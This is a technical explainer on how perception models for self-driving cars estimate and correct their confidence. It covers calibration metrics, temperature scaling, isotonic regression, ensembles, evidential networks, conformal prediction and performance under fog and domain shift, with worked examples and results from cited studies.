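Many forecasters output several possible paths with a probability for each, such as 0.7 for a pedestrian waiting at the kerb and 0.3 for crossing. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 30% of the paths it gives a probability of 0.3 should turn out to be the one taken. No real path matches a predicted one exactly, so the tester needs a rule for deciding which predicted path counts as correct. The simplest rule is to pick the nearest, but this always counts one path as correct, even if the pedestrian turned round and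 walked away, which none of the paths predicted. A better rule counts a path as correct only if it is within some distance of the real one, say two metres, and treats "none of these" as an outcome with its own probability.

A proper score avoids the matching rule. If path $k$ has probability $\pi_k$ and spreads its predicted positions according to a density $f_k$, the penalty for a true position $y$ is

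$$-\log \sum_k \pi_k f_k(y)$$

This is again the NLL, which rises if the forecaster gave the right path a low probability, or if the region around that path was badly placed or the wrong size. As before, a poor result doesn't show which of these went wrong.

Road users' movements also depend on one another. When two cars meet at a narrow gap and exactly one of them goes first, a forecaster that gives each car a 0.5 probability of going first is perfectly calibrated for both. A planner that treats the two forecasts as independent will assign a 25% chance to both cars going at once and a 25% chance to neither going, although these outcomes never happen in this example. To detect this error, a tester has to score the pair of movements together.

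### One in a million

High confidence is where calibration matters most for safety and where a test says least about it. Suppose a detector reports that certain stretches of road are clear with a confidence of 0.999999, which is a claim to be wrong once in a million times. (In the standard 16-bit number format, which many chips use to run networks quickly, the largest value below 1 is about 0.9995, so the detector couldn't even express the claim.)

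On a test set of 10,000 such cases, a detector with the claimed error rate of one in a million would be expected to make 0.01 errors, so it would probably make none. By the rule of three, a test with no errors shows only that the error rate is below about one in 3,300, which is 300 times the claimed rate. A detector with a true error rate of one in 10,000, a hundred times the claimed rate, would have a 37% chance of making no errors on the same test.

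Expected calibration error (ECE) does not help detect overconfidence when the claimed error rate is very low. If a model claimed an error rate of one in a million and the true rate were one in 1,000, a thousand times higher, the gap between confidence and accuracy would be about 0.1 percentage points, much smaller than the ordinary random variation in the other bins.

*Beyond ECE* (2026) proposes the Calibrated Size Ratio, a measure aimed at overconfident errors. It depends only on the confidences of the wrong predictions, is close to 1 for a calibrated model, and rises above 1 when wrong predictions carry too much confidence. One way to get such a ratio is to count each error at confidence $c$ as $1/(1-c)$ predictions, add these counts, and divide by the size of the test set. If a detector makes 10,000 predictions at confidence 0.999999, a single error counts as a million predictions and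 gives a ratio of 100, which is strong evidence that the confidence is too high. With no errors the ratio is 0, which happens in 99% of such tests for a calibrated detector and nearly as often for a slightly worse one.

The three million error-free cases needed to support the claim would have to be independent. A camera running at 30 frames a second records that many frames in under 28 hours, but those hours might contain only a few thousand separate encounters with pedestrians, all in one city and one week's weather.

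The labels would also have to be more accurate than people can usually make them. If annotators mislabel one case in 1,000, a million cases contain about 1,000 wrong labels and, if the claim is true, one error by the detector. To find that error, engineers would have to recheck by hand every case where the detector and the labels disagree. Even then, they would miss any pedestrian that both the detector and the annotators had overlooked.

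## How models produce and correct their confidence

Once a test shows that a detector is overconfident, engineers can correct it in several ways. The methods that need the least computing leave the trained network alone and change only its output numbers. Others run several networks, or train one network to estimate its own uncertainty. These methods differ greatly in how much computing they need in the car, and all depend on what the network has encoded about the scene.

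### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 for pedestrian, cyclist and post, the probabilities are:

| Temperature | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

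Engineers choose $T$ by running the trained network on labelled images it didn't train on and taking the value that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood. An overconfident network gets a temperature above 1. A fairly small set of images is enough because the method fits only one number. In the car, it adds one division per score.

Changing $T$ never changes the ranking of the classes for an object, so the network's answers and accuracy stay the same. It can, however, change which of two objects has the higher top probability. Suppose one object has class scores of 3, 0 and 0, and another has 2, 0 and −10. Their top probabilities are 0.91 and 0.88 at $T = 1$, but 0.69 and 0.73 at $T = 2$.

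The method is limited because it applies the same correction to every input. If a network is overconfident about distant pedestrians but well calibrated on nearby cars, the fitted temperature will suit the cars, because there are more of them. The gain can also be small. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti, 2026) cites a driving model by Ozkan and colleagues for which temperature scaling lowered the ECE only from 4.3% to 3.8%.

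### Isotonic regression

No temperature can repair a network that is overconfident at 0.6 and underconfident at 0.9. Isotonic regression can, because it assumes only that higher confidence should never mean a lower chance of being right. It takes held-out boxes with confidences $c_i$ and outcomes $y_i$ (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), and finds the function $f$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \bigl(f(c_i) - y_i\bigr)^2$$

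among all functions that never decrease. The usual algorithm sorts the boxes by confidence and averages neighbours wherever the outcomes go down instead of up. With six boxes:

| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original confidence | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrected confidence | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The correct box at 0.62 comes before a wrong one at 0.70, so both get a corrected confidence of 0.5. Three correct boxes in a row were enough for a corrected confidence of 1, which is dangerous. Isotonic regression therefore needs far more held-out data than temperature scaling, particularly at high confidence, where errors are rare. Once fitted, it runs in the car as a simple lookup table.

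Kılınç and colleagues compared it with two alternatives for predicting whether a driver on a motorway will change lanes within four seconds. The data came from drone recordings made in sunny daytime weather. One alternative, beta calibration, fits a smooth curve with three adjustable numbers. The other, Venn-ABERS, runs isotonic regression twice for each new case, once assuming the driver will change lanes and once assuming the driver won't. It outputs the range between the two results, and a wide range is a sign that the correction rests on little data.

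| Correction | ECE, model A | ECE, model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3% | 5.6% |
| Isotonic regression | 3.6% | 2.2% |
| Beta calibration | 5.4% | 3.1% |
| Venn-ABERS | 4.1% | 3.4% |

Isotonic regression did best on both models. It lowered model A's accuracy by 0.4 points and raised model B's by 0.6. Accuracy can change here because the study corrected each class separately and then rescaled the results to add up to 1. Venn-ABERS took 1.1 milliseconds per frame, about 67 times as long as model B's prediction but well within the 40 milliseconds between frames. Model A is a mixture of bell curves and model B is a large set of decision trees, so neither is a neural network. Kılınç and colleagues suspect that the models' errors were fairly small before correction because the models are simple.

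Isotonic regression uses only the confidence score, so it corrects any two boxes scored 0.8 in the same way. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) uses decision trees trained on 68 features of each box from the detector YOLOv8x, such as its size, its overlap with stronger boxes, and the probabilities of the other classes. The trees output a new probability that the box is real, with an ECE of 0.11 percentage points on separate road images. This result is less impressive than it looks, because the training frames had about 150 candidate boxes each, and a low average error is easy to achieve if most of those are false boxes with probabilities near zero.

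### Ensembles and dropout

A deep ensemble is a group of networks, often about five, that engineers train separately on the same task from different random starting weights. All of them process the same image, and the system averages their probabilities. Where the training data does not determine the answer, the networks tend to give different answers, so their disagreement indicates epistemic uncertainty.

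The usual way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty uses entropy. In bits it is $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, so a certain answer has an entropy of 0 and an even choice between two classes has an entropy of 1. For $M$ members with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and average $\bar p$,

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\text{remainder}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

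The remainder, called the mutual information, is zero when all members agree. The table shows three roadside shapes that four members must label "pedestrian" or "post".

| Each member's probability for "pedestrian" | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

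The average predictions for the top two shapes are identical. All members give the top shape a probability near 0.5, perhaps because it is blurred, while for the middle shape they make confident predictions that contradict each other. Averaging also reduces overconfidence, since predictions of 0.99 and 0.01 average to 0.5.

The method fails in the case shown in the bottom row. Four networks with the same design and training images can easily share a mistake, and if all four confidently label a post a pedestrian, the calculated epistemic uncertainty is zero.

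Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with a single network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step so that the network doesn't rely on any one of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training. In Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on, run the same image through the network perhaps 20 times with different units switched off, and treat the 20 outputs as the members of an ensemble. This avoids having to train and store several networks. However, the amount of disagreement among the outputs depends partly on the share of units switched off, which an engineer chooses, so the disagreement isn't a pure measure of what the network hasn't learned.

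Computation at run time is the main obstacle in a car. Taylor and colleagues timed YOLOv8x at 0.15 to 0.17 seconds per frame on a laptop's graphics chip. Running five such detectors one after another would take about 0.8 seconds, during which a car at 40 km/h travels nearly 9 metres. A car's computer is faster and can run the detectors in parallel, but it still has to do five times the computation. In *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026), Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues conclude that this computation limits the use of both methods in real-time detection.

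### Uncertainty from a single pass

Ries and colleagues use a much cheaper method for box positions. For each box coordinate, their network outputs a position $\mu$ and an expected error $\sigma$, and training minimises

$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log \sigma$$

where $y$ is the true position. If $\sigma$ is too small, the first term becomes very large whenever the box is wrong, and if $\sigma$ is too large, the second term grows. For objects whose squared error averages 16 square pixels, the loss is lowest at $\sigma = 4$ pixels. This adds almost nothing to the running time. According to earlier work that the study cites, the expected error is larger for objects that are distant, partly hidden or in poor images, so it measures mainly aleatoric uncertainty. Nothing in the loss makes $\sigma$ large for an object unlike any in the training set.

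Evidential networks are an attempt to get epistemic uncertainty from one pass as well. Instead of one list of class probabilities, an evidential network outputs a distribution over possible lists. For each class $k$ it computes an amount of evidence $e_k$, which can't be negative, and then

$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_k \alpha_k, \qquad \text{average probability of class } k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}$$

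The numbers $\alpha_k$ define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. It is wide when the total $S$ is small and narrow when $S$ is large. The entropy formula for ensembles also applies to this distribution, which takes the place of the ensemble members, and the result can be calculated directly without sampling.

| Evidence for pedestrian, cyclist, post | Average probabilities | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
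|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 199, 99, 99 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.00 |

An ordinary network would output the same three probabilities in both cases. A planner could use the evidential output to distinguish an object that is ambiguous despite ample evidence from one for which the network has little evidence.

It is hard to train a network to learn the right amount of evidence. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman argued in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) that the usual training losses give a network no incentive to represent its epistemic uncertainty faithfully. Training labels identify the objects but don't specify how wide the distribution should be. Suppose a training set contains identical blurred shapes, of which 70% are pedestrians and 30% are posts. A common loss adds the squared error of the average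 probabilities to the variance of the distribution. This loss is lowest when the averages are 0.7 and 0.3 and the variance is zero, which would require infinite evidence. In practice, engineers add a penalty on misplaced evidence, which makes the ideal amount finite. But that amount depends on how heavily they weight the penalty, and it is the same whether the training set has ten of these shapes or ten million, even though epistemic uncertainty is supposed to shrink as the data grow.

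*Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding*, a recent study, illustrates how uneven the results can be. It applied the same evidential training to three networks that label every pixel of a street scene as path, object or background. The images came from cameras on bicycles in Lisbon.

| Network | Pixels correct | ECE | Epistemic uncertainty, correct pixels | Epistemic uncertainty, wrong pixels |
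|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 96.9% | 8.6% | 0.034 | 0.078 |
| Mask2Former | 97.3% | 5.2% | 0.222 | 0.224 |
| SegFormer | 96.0% | 9.8% | 0.042 | 0.087 |

Mask2Former was the most accurate and best calibrated of the three networks, but its epistemic uncertainty was nearly the same for pixels it classified correctly and incorrectly, so it was useless for flagging errors. In the other two networks, this uncertainty was about twice as high for incorrect pixels as for correct ones. An evidential output that works on one network therefore needs to be tested again on another. The comparison is also flawed because other software produced most of the "true" labels and people checked only a sample.

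There is little agreement on how to compare these methods. Manchingal points out that researchers report mutual information for some and variance for others, which makes systematic comparison hard.

### Feature collapse

If a pedestrian and an inflatable advertising figure produce the same features, or numbers in the representation, every later stage has to output the same probabilities, evidence and expected error for both. Researchers call this feature collapse. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression can't distinguish the two objects, because they start from the same scores.

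Ordinary training makes collapse likely. A classifier that has to separate pedestrians, cyclists and cars can get a low loss by keeping only the features that distinguish those classes. If being tall, narrow and upright is enough to identify the pedestrians in the training set, training does little to preserve the difference between skin and nylon. The classifier then represents the advertising figure much as it does a pedestrian, and labels it as one with high confidence.

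An ensemble is a partial exception because each member computes its own features, and one member's features may preserve the difference. Monte Carlo dropout helps only if the difference is still present at the layers where it switches units off.

Distance-aware methods try to preserve the difference during training and then measure how far a new input is from familiar ones. A well-known example is SNGP, which Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*. It relies on layers that add a change $g(x)$ to their input, so the output is $x + g(x)$. Training limits the size of the weights so that $g$ can alter the distance between two inputs by at most a factor $c$ below 1. For any two inputs $x$ and $x'$, the distance $d$ between the layer's outputs then satisfies

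$$(1-c)\,\lVert x - x' \rVert \;\le\; d \;\le\; (1+c)\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

The lower limit rules out complete collapse in that layer. SNGP also replaces the last layer with one whose uncertainty grows as features move away from those of the training images. SNGP needs only one pass, so it suits a car far better than an ensemble does.

However, the lower limit is weak in a deep network. With $c = 0.5$, ten layers guarantee only that two inputs keep about a thousandth of their original distance, and with $c = 0.9$ only one ten-billionth. Actual networks probably do much better than this worst case, but that expectation is based on experience rather than the formula. Many image networks also contain layers that shrink the image, and the formula doesn't apply to those layers.

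A more basic problem is deciding which differences between images should count. A pedestrian who moves half a metre to the left changes thousands of pixels, while the presence of a child in a dark coat in front of a dark hedge changes hardly any. A useful representation has to ignore the first difference and keep the second, and pixel distance is no help in deciding which to keep.

### Conformal prediction

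Conformal prediction doesn't try to produce a better probability. It turns the output of any model into a set of answers that contains the true one at a rate the engineer chooses. The common version, split conformal prediction, works as follows for a classifier:

1. Set aside $n$ labelled examples that played no part in training.
2. For each one, calculate a score that is high when the model did badly, such as 1 minus the probability it gave the true class.
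3. Choose an error rate $\alpha$, sort the scores from low to high, and take the one in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. This is the threshold.
4. For a new input, output every class whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 999 held-out scores and an error rate of 1%, the threshold is the 990th smallest score, because $1000 \times 0.99 = 990$. If that score is 0.97, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.03. An object with probabilities of 0.84 for pedestrian, 0.11 for cyclist and 0.04 for post gets all three labels, while one with 0.98, 0.02 and 0.00 gets only "pedestrian".

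If the new case comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000 combined scores. So it has a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990, in which case the set includes the true class. This holds even if the model is badly miscalibrated or inaccurate, although an inaccurate model will produce large sets.

When the model predicts a position or a speed, the score is usually the size of the error, and the output is an interval around the prediction. In the car, the method requires one comparison per class or one addition per interval.

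The method needs at least 99 held-out examples for a 1% error rate and at least 999,999 for one in a million. With only 50 examples, a 1% error rate would require the 51st smallest of 50 scores, which doesn't exist, so the prediction set has to contain every class.

#### What the guarantee covers

The set is guaranteed to contain the truth with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$ on average over all the cases the system meets, but not for each kind of case. If 95% of cases are in daylight with an error rate of 0.5%, and the other 5% are at night with an error rate of 10.5%, the overall rate is 1.0%, which satisfies the guarantee for $\alpha = 0.01$. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026), which uses the method to predict where moving objects will be, notes that its guarantee doesn't apply to any particular scene. The guarantee also doesn't cover times between the ones in the calculation.

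Engineers can calculate a separate threshold for each class or each kind of weather, and the guarantee then holds within each group. But each group needs its own held-out examples, and the guarantee doesn't extend to groups that nobody thought to define.

The average also covers all the sets of examples that engineers might have held out. A car uses only one of these sets, and an unlucky one can permanently raise its error rate. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) gives 95% confidence that the target rate is met by moving the threshold up the sorted list by a fraction $\sqrt{\ln(20)/(2n)}$ of its length, where $n$ is the number of held-out examples. With 999 examples that is 3.9 percentage points, which puts the threshold for a 1% target past the end of the list. An exact binomial calculation raises the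 threshold only from the 990th score to the 995th.

Finally, new cases have to resemble the held-out ones. The technical condition is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new cases together is equally likely. A change in the weather can violate this condition, and so can a careless split of video, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If one frame is in the held-out set and the next is in the test set, the method will appear to work very well, but the test will be weak evidence of how it will perform on a new drive.

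#### Results on road images

Ries and colleagues applied the method to the boxes predicted by a small detector on three driving datasets. A box has four coordinates, and the interval for each had a 10% error rate. In the worst case the four errors never coincide, so the guarantee for the whole box is only $1 - 4 \times 0.1 = 60\%$. They compared fixed-width intervals with intervals scaled by the network's expected error $\sigma$. "Overlap" is the intersection over union of the enlarged box and the true one, and higher values mean less wasted space.

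| Dataset | Fixed width: boxes covered | Fixed width: overlap | Scaled: boxes covered | Scaled: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 75% | 75% | 72% | 80% |
| BDD | 74% | 43% | 72% | 46% |
| CODA | 72% | 45% | 70% | 51% |

Scaling produced tighter boxes but lowered coverage by two or three points, leaving it well above 60%. Correcting $\sigma$ with isotonic regression beforehand made little further difference to the overlap. The detector used for CODA was trained on BDD, so CODA was unfamiliar to it, but the held-out scores came from CODA itself. The results therefore don't show what happens when conditions change after the thresholds are set.

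Coverage of 72% would be far too low for a car that has to pass a pedestrian. When the study halved the error rate per coordinate on KITTI and allowed for uncertainty about the class, coverage rose to 88%, but the overlap fell to 70% with scaling and 59% without it. Guaranteeing 99% coverage for the whole box would require an error rate of 0.25% per coordinate and even wider margins.

The size of the class sets depends heavily on the score used. On KITTI, the detector named the right class more than 99% of the time, yet at a 1% error rate one standard score produced sets averaging 3.5 classes. With a version that penalises long lists, the average was 1.8. Both scores produced sets that included the true class more than 99.8% of the time. Penso regards such sets as well suited to medicine, where a short list of possible diagnoses saves a doctor time and the doctor makes the final decision.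 In driving, a planner that receives "pedestrian or post" has to treat the object as a pedestrian.

Few studies directly compare conformal prediction with other families of methods. Taylor and colleagues report one comparison, by Timans and colleagues, which used everyday photographs and aimed to cover 90% of boxes. Conformal intervals covered 88%, and intervals from a deep ensemble covered 21%. The ensemble's spread measured how much its members disagreed and had not been calibrated to the size of their actual errors.

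Other results fall further short of their targets. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Instance Segmentation* (2026) gives several candidate outlines for each object instead of one. This raised the share of vehicles with at least one good outline from 66% to 84%, against a target of 90%. The Lisbon study rejects pixels whose uncertainty is above a threshold for their class. SegFormer's reported error on accepted "path" pixels was 42%, against a target of 2%. That figure is hard to believe, because another table in the study shows that 93% of the pixels SegFormer labelled "path" were path. The 42% is close to the 41% of true path that SegFormer missed, so it may measure a different kind of error from the one the study defines.

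#### Guarantees for missed objects

Enlarging boxes doesn't help when the detector misses an object entirely. Timans and colleagues' figure of 88%, for example, includes only objects that the detector found. Taylor and colleagues describe a study of railway signals in which two of three detectors couldn't reach the target, however large the margins were, because they produced no detections in some images.

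Conformal risk control, a generalisation of the method, can limit misses directly. Engineers choose the confidence threshold $\tau$ above which the detector keeps a box. For each held-out image they calculate the fraction of objects missed at that threshold, and they take the highest $\tau$ for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\tau) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $\hat R(\tau)$ is the average fraction missed over $n$ images. With 100 images and a limit of 20%, the average in the held-out images can be at most 19.2%. The expected fraction missed in a new image is then no more than 20%, again provided that it resembles the held-out ones.

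Taylor and colleagues tried this with YOLOv8x, using a separate threshold for each kind of weather. On DAWN, a collection of about 1,000 traffic photographs in fog, rain, snow and sand, the detector missed 18.8% to 19.4% of objects, as intended, and produced 1.6 to 6.2 false boxes per image. On night-time images from BDD100K, it produced 43 to 117 false boxes per image when held to the same limit on missed objects. With a threshold from clear days, it missed 28% to 36%. A car couldn't brake for dozens of false objects in every frame, so the guarantee held at night but had no practical use with this detector.

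The number of false alarms varies similarly in medicine. Taylor and colleagues cite a study of lung scans in which a detector found 91% of the nodules that at least three radiologists had marked, with 2.25 false alarms per scan. On a set that included nodules with less agreement among the radiologists, the detector produced 118 false alarms per scan.

Some limits on the rate of missed objects can't be met at any confidence threshold. Even when Taylor and colleagues kept every box with a confidence above 0.001, between 11% and 18% of the objects had no matching box.

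## What happens to confidence in fog, in new places and on unknown objects

Engineers fit calibration temperatures, lookup tables and thresholds on labelled examples before the car drives. The car then applies the same numbers wherever it goes, including places where the detector makes different errors.

Suppose that on clear days 80% of the boxes a detector scores at 0.9 contain a real object. A correction fitted on those days turns every 0.9 into 0.8. In fog the share might fall to 60%, in which case the corrected score is still too high but closer than the original. But the share could also rise to 95%, if fog hides everything except nearby objects that are easy to recognise. The original score would then be 5 points too low, and the corrected score 15 points too low.

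Kuzucu and colleagues found a case where correcting a detector's confidence made its calibration worse. Deformable DETR had a calibration error (D-ECE) of 12.8% on a standard collection of everyday photographs. Isotonic regression fitted on other photographs from the same collection reduced this to 1.3%. When they fitted it on a different collection of everyday photographs, the error rose to 14.2%, higher than with no correction, even though only the source of the photographs had changed and no fog was involved.

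### Corrupted images and a second city

Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues ran the best-known early benchmark of this problem in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They tested classifiers for images, text and online adverts on increasingly altered data, such as photographs with more and more blur. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the alterations grew, for every method of estimating confidence. Temperature scaling did well on unaltered data but fell behind other methods on altered data, where deep ensembles generally did best.

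Driving needs detectors, which have to find objects as well as classify them. *Query2Uncertainty* tests confidence corrections on two 3D detectors, one using cameras and one using lidar, and proposes a correction that depends on how familiar each object is. These detectors start each frame with a fixed set of "queries", here 900 lists of 256 numbers each. The network uses the sensor data to refine each list until it describes one candidate object, then reads the object's class and bounding box from it. To measure familiarity, the researchers collected the final queries for objects the detector had found correctly in its training data and fitted a probability density to them. A new query where this density is low probably comes from an object or scene unlike those in training.

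The density then adjusts the temperature for each query $q$:

$$T(q) = T\,\bigl(1 + \gamma \tanh(s\,z(q))\bigr)$$

Here $z(q)$ is how many standard deviations the query's rescaled log-density is above or below the average on the calibration data, $s$ is a fitted sensitivity, and $\gamma$ limits how far the temperature can move. With $T = 1.5$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $s = -1$, a typical query keeps a temperature of 1.5, while a rarer query, two standard deviations below average, gets 2.2. These detectors convert each raw score $x$ separately, as $1/(1+e^{-x/T})$, so a raw score of 3 gives a confidence of 0.88 for the typical query and 0.79 for the rarer one. For isotonic regression, the method adds a weighted density term to the confidence before fitting the curve.

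The data came from nuScenes, a collection of street scenes recorded in Boston and Singapore. To simulate bad conditions, the researchers added ten kinds of artificial corruption at three strengths. In a separate experiment, they trained and corrected the camera detector on Boston scenes and tested it on Singapore, where people drive on the left. The table gives the D-ECE, with each correction fitted separately for each class.

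| Correction | Camera, familiar | Camera, corrupted | Camera, Singapore | Lidar, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 22.5% |
| Temperature | 5.3% | 10.3% | 8.5% | 13.4% |
| Isotonic | 3.0% | 7.4% | 5.1% | 7.1% |
| Isotonic with density | 3.0% | 7.2% | 3.6% | 6.9% |

Ordinary isotonic regression removes 65% of the camera detector's error on familiar scenes and 43% on corrupted ones, so it loses much of its value under shift but still helps considerably. Most of the improvement comes from correcting each class separately. Corrections that treat all classes alike leave the camera detector's error at about 12% on corrupted data, close to that of the uncorrected detector. *Query2Uncertainty* describes ordinary corrections in general as ending up this close, but the description fits only those that treat all classes alike.

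Density adds little on corrupted camera images, where a simpler and faster density model gave 7.43%, compared with 7.45% without density. The gain is more convincing in Singapore and in the error that accounts for position, which fell from 24.3% to 22.2% for corrupted camera images and from 11.1% to 9.3% for lidar.

Deep ensembles did poorly here. Even on familiar scenes, an ensemble of six camera networks had a D-ECE of 9.1%, slightly worse than one uncorrected network, and average precision fell from 38% to 33%. Classifiers' probabilities for an image can simply be averaged, but six detectors produce six sets of boxes, and software first has to decide which boxes belong to the same object. In crowded scenes, the software tended to merge neighbouring traffic cones and barriers. Ovadia and colleagues' result for classifiers therefore can't be assumed to hold for detectors, at least until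 someone solves the merging problem.

### Fog and missed objects

Much of the research on fog uses artificial fog, because real foggy images with labels are scarce. The usual formula mixes the true colour $J$ of each point with the colour $A$ of the fog according to its distance $d$:

$$I = J e^{-\beta d} + A\,(1 - e^{-\beta d})$$

With $\beta = 0.03$ per metre, a visibility of about 100 metres, a pedestrian 10 metres away keeps 74% of their contrast and one 50 metres away keeps 22%. This loss of contrast creates aleatoric uncertainty, and correcting the confidence cannot restore the contrast.

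Kuzucu and colleagues tested this on Foggy Cityscapes, a set of German street scenes with fog added by that formula. According to Taylor and colleagues' summary, isotonic regression lowered the calibration error LaECE₀ from 18.5% to 10.0%, but fog still made the boxes fit worse. The transferred correction helped here, unlike with the everyday photographs. It would give a planner a more accurate estimate of how bad the boxes were, so the planner could slow down.

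Artificial fog is also an unreliable substitute for real fog. One training method that Taylor and colleagues review raised a detector's average precision on Foggy Cityscapes from 23% to 42%. When they tried the method on real fog, the detector scored roughly 20%, within about a point of the comparison.

The larger problem under shift is the objects that the detector misses entirely. Oksuz and colleagues trained detectors on nuImages, a street-image dataset related to nuScenes, and tested them on BDD45K, 45,000 images from a different driving dataset. They chose the confidence thresholds on familiar images, as a developer would have to. According to Taylor and colleagues' summary, a version of the detector Faster R-CNN missed 58.1% of the objects, even though a box needed an overlap of only 0.1 to count. Of the boxes it kept, 13.2% were false.

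For every 1,000 objects, this means about 480 boxes, some 64 of them false, and 581 missed objects, or about nine misses for every false box. The test pools all kinds of weather and many objects are presumably small or distant, so the figure is weak evidence about pedestrians close to the car. But it shows that a threshold that balances misses and false boxes in one dataset can produce far more of one than the other in a different dataset.

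### What a limit on missed objects assumes

Conformal risk control sets a detector's threshold to limit the expected share of objects it misses. Taylor and colleagues kept YOLOv8x within a 20% limit on the DAWN photographs by using a separate threshold for each kind of weather. When they used one threshold for all weather, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog and exceeded the limit there in 98% of 200 random splits of the data. This did not violate the guarantee, which covers only the average across all kinds of weather.

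A car with separate thresholds has to select the right one for the conditions. The researchers tried to recognise the weather from the camera image, but their attempts did not isolate fog, the condition where the single threshold failed. Using the wrong threshold brings back the original problem, as the clear-day threshold did at night.

Even with the right label, the same thing can happen within one kind of weather, because the consecutive images a car records are not a random sample of those used to set the threshold. Suppose half of the fog images show light fog, in which the detector misses 5% of objects, and half show dense fog, in which it misses 35%. The average is 20%, which meets the guarantee, but a car that drives into dense fog will miss 35% of objects for as long as the fog lasts, perhaps for hours. DAWN has only 256 usable fog images, so dividing them much further would be hard.

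A version of the guarantee covers data that don't match, but it adds a penalty, from 0 to 1, for how much the two distributions differ. If the new images are easy to tell apart from the old ones, the penalty is close to 1, and the limit on missed objects rises above 100%. Nobody can calculate the penalty in practice.

Taylor and colleagues propose an alternative that doesn't need a weather label. The engineer decides how many false alarms, $\lambda$, are worth accepting to avoid one missed object. If a box has probability $p$ of being real, keeping it costs $1-p$ false alarms on average, and dropping it costs $\lambda p$. The system should therefore keep the box whenever

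$$p \ge \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 10$, the rule keeps every box with a probability of at least 9.1%. This makes the trade-off explicit, but it depends on $p$ being right. The extra model that estimates $p$ was very well calibrated on ordinary road images, but in DAWN's fog, 17% of the boxes near the 9.1% cut-off were real, so the detector was underconfident there. A true probability of 17% corresponds to $\lambda \approx 5$, so an engineer who chose to allow ten false alarms per avoided miss would get a system that allowed only about five and dropped real objects it should have kept. Taylor and colleagues plan to add a guarantee on misses to this rule too, but it would rest on the same assumption as before.

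### A new place without labels

A company that expands to another city soon has plenty of recordings from there, but labelling them takes time, so it would be useful to calibrate the network with unlabelled images alone. Penso studied this for image classifiers moved from one kind of picture to another, such as from product photographs to clip art, and found that earlier methods tended to overestimate how often the network was right.

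Engineers need to know the network's accuracy to choose a temperature. When the new images have no labels, the earlier methods use its accuracy on the familiar ones. If the network is right on 90% of the familiar images but only 60% of the new ones, the temperature comes out too low and the network remains overconfident. Two of these methods try to correct for this by giving more weight to familiar images that resemble the new ones. Penso grouped the familiar images by how closely they resembled the new ones and found about the same accuracy in every group, so changing their weights could not lower the accuracy estimate.

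In one set of experiments, these two methods produced average temperatures of about 1.5 and 1.6. The best temperature, calculated using labels for the new images, would have been 2.9. For raw scores of 6, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1.5 gives the top class a confidence of 0.95, while 2.9 gives it about 0.77.

Penso's own method first estimates the overall accuracy on the new images. The simplest estimator uses a confidence threshold. If the network gets 10% of the familiar images wrong, the estimator finds the confidence below which 10% of the familiar images lie. If 40% of the new images lie below that threshold, the estimated accuracy on them is 60%. The method then multiplies the accuracy of each confidence bin by the ratio of the new overall accuracy to the familiar one, so a bin with 95% accuracy on familiar images has an estimated accuracy of $95 \times 60/90 \approx 63\%$ on new ones.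 It then picks the temperature that brings the confidence on the new images closest to these estimates.

The main results used a more complex estimator. It is trained on 50 altered copies of the familiar images to learn how accuracy falls as their features change.

| Method | Average calibration error on new images |
|---|---|
| No correction | 31.3% |
| Temperature from familiar images | 16.7% |
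| The two reweighting methods | 22.1% and 24.4% |
| Penso's method | 7.9% |
| Temperature from labelled new images | 5.2% |

These averages cover nine pairs of picture types and one way of adapting the network. The method can fail in individual cases. For one pair, with another way of adapting the network, it raised the error from 15.9% to 18.6%.

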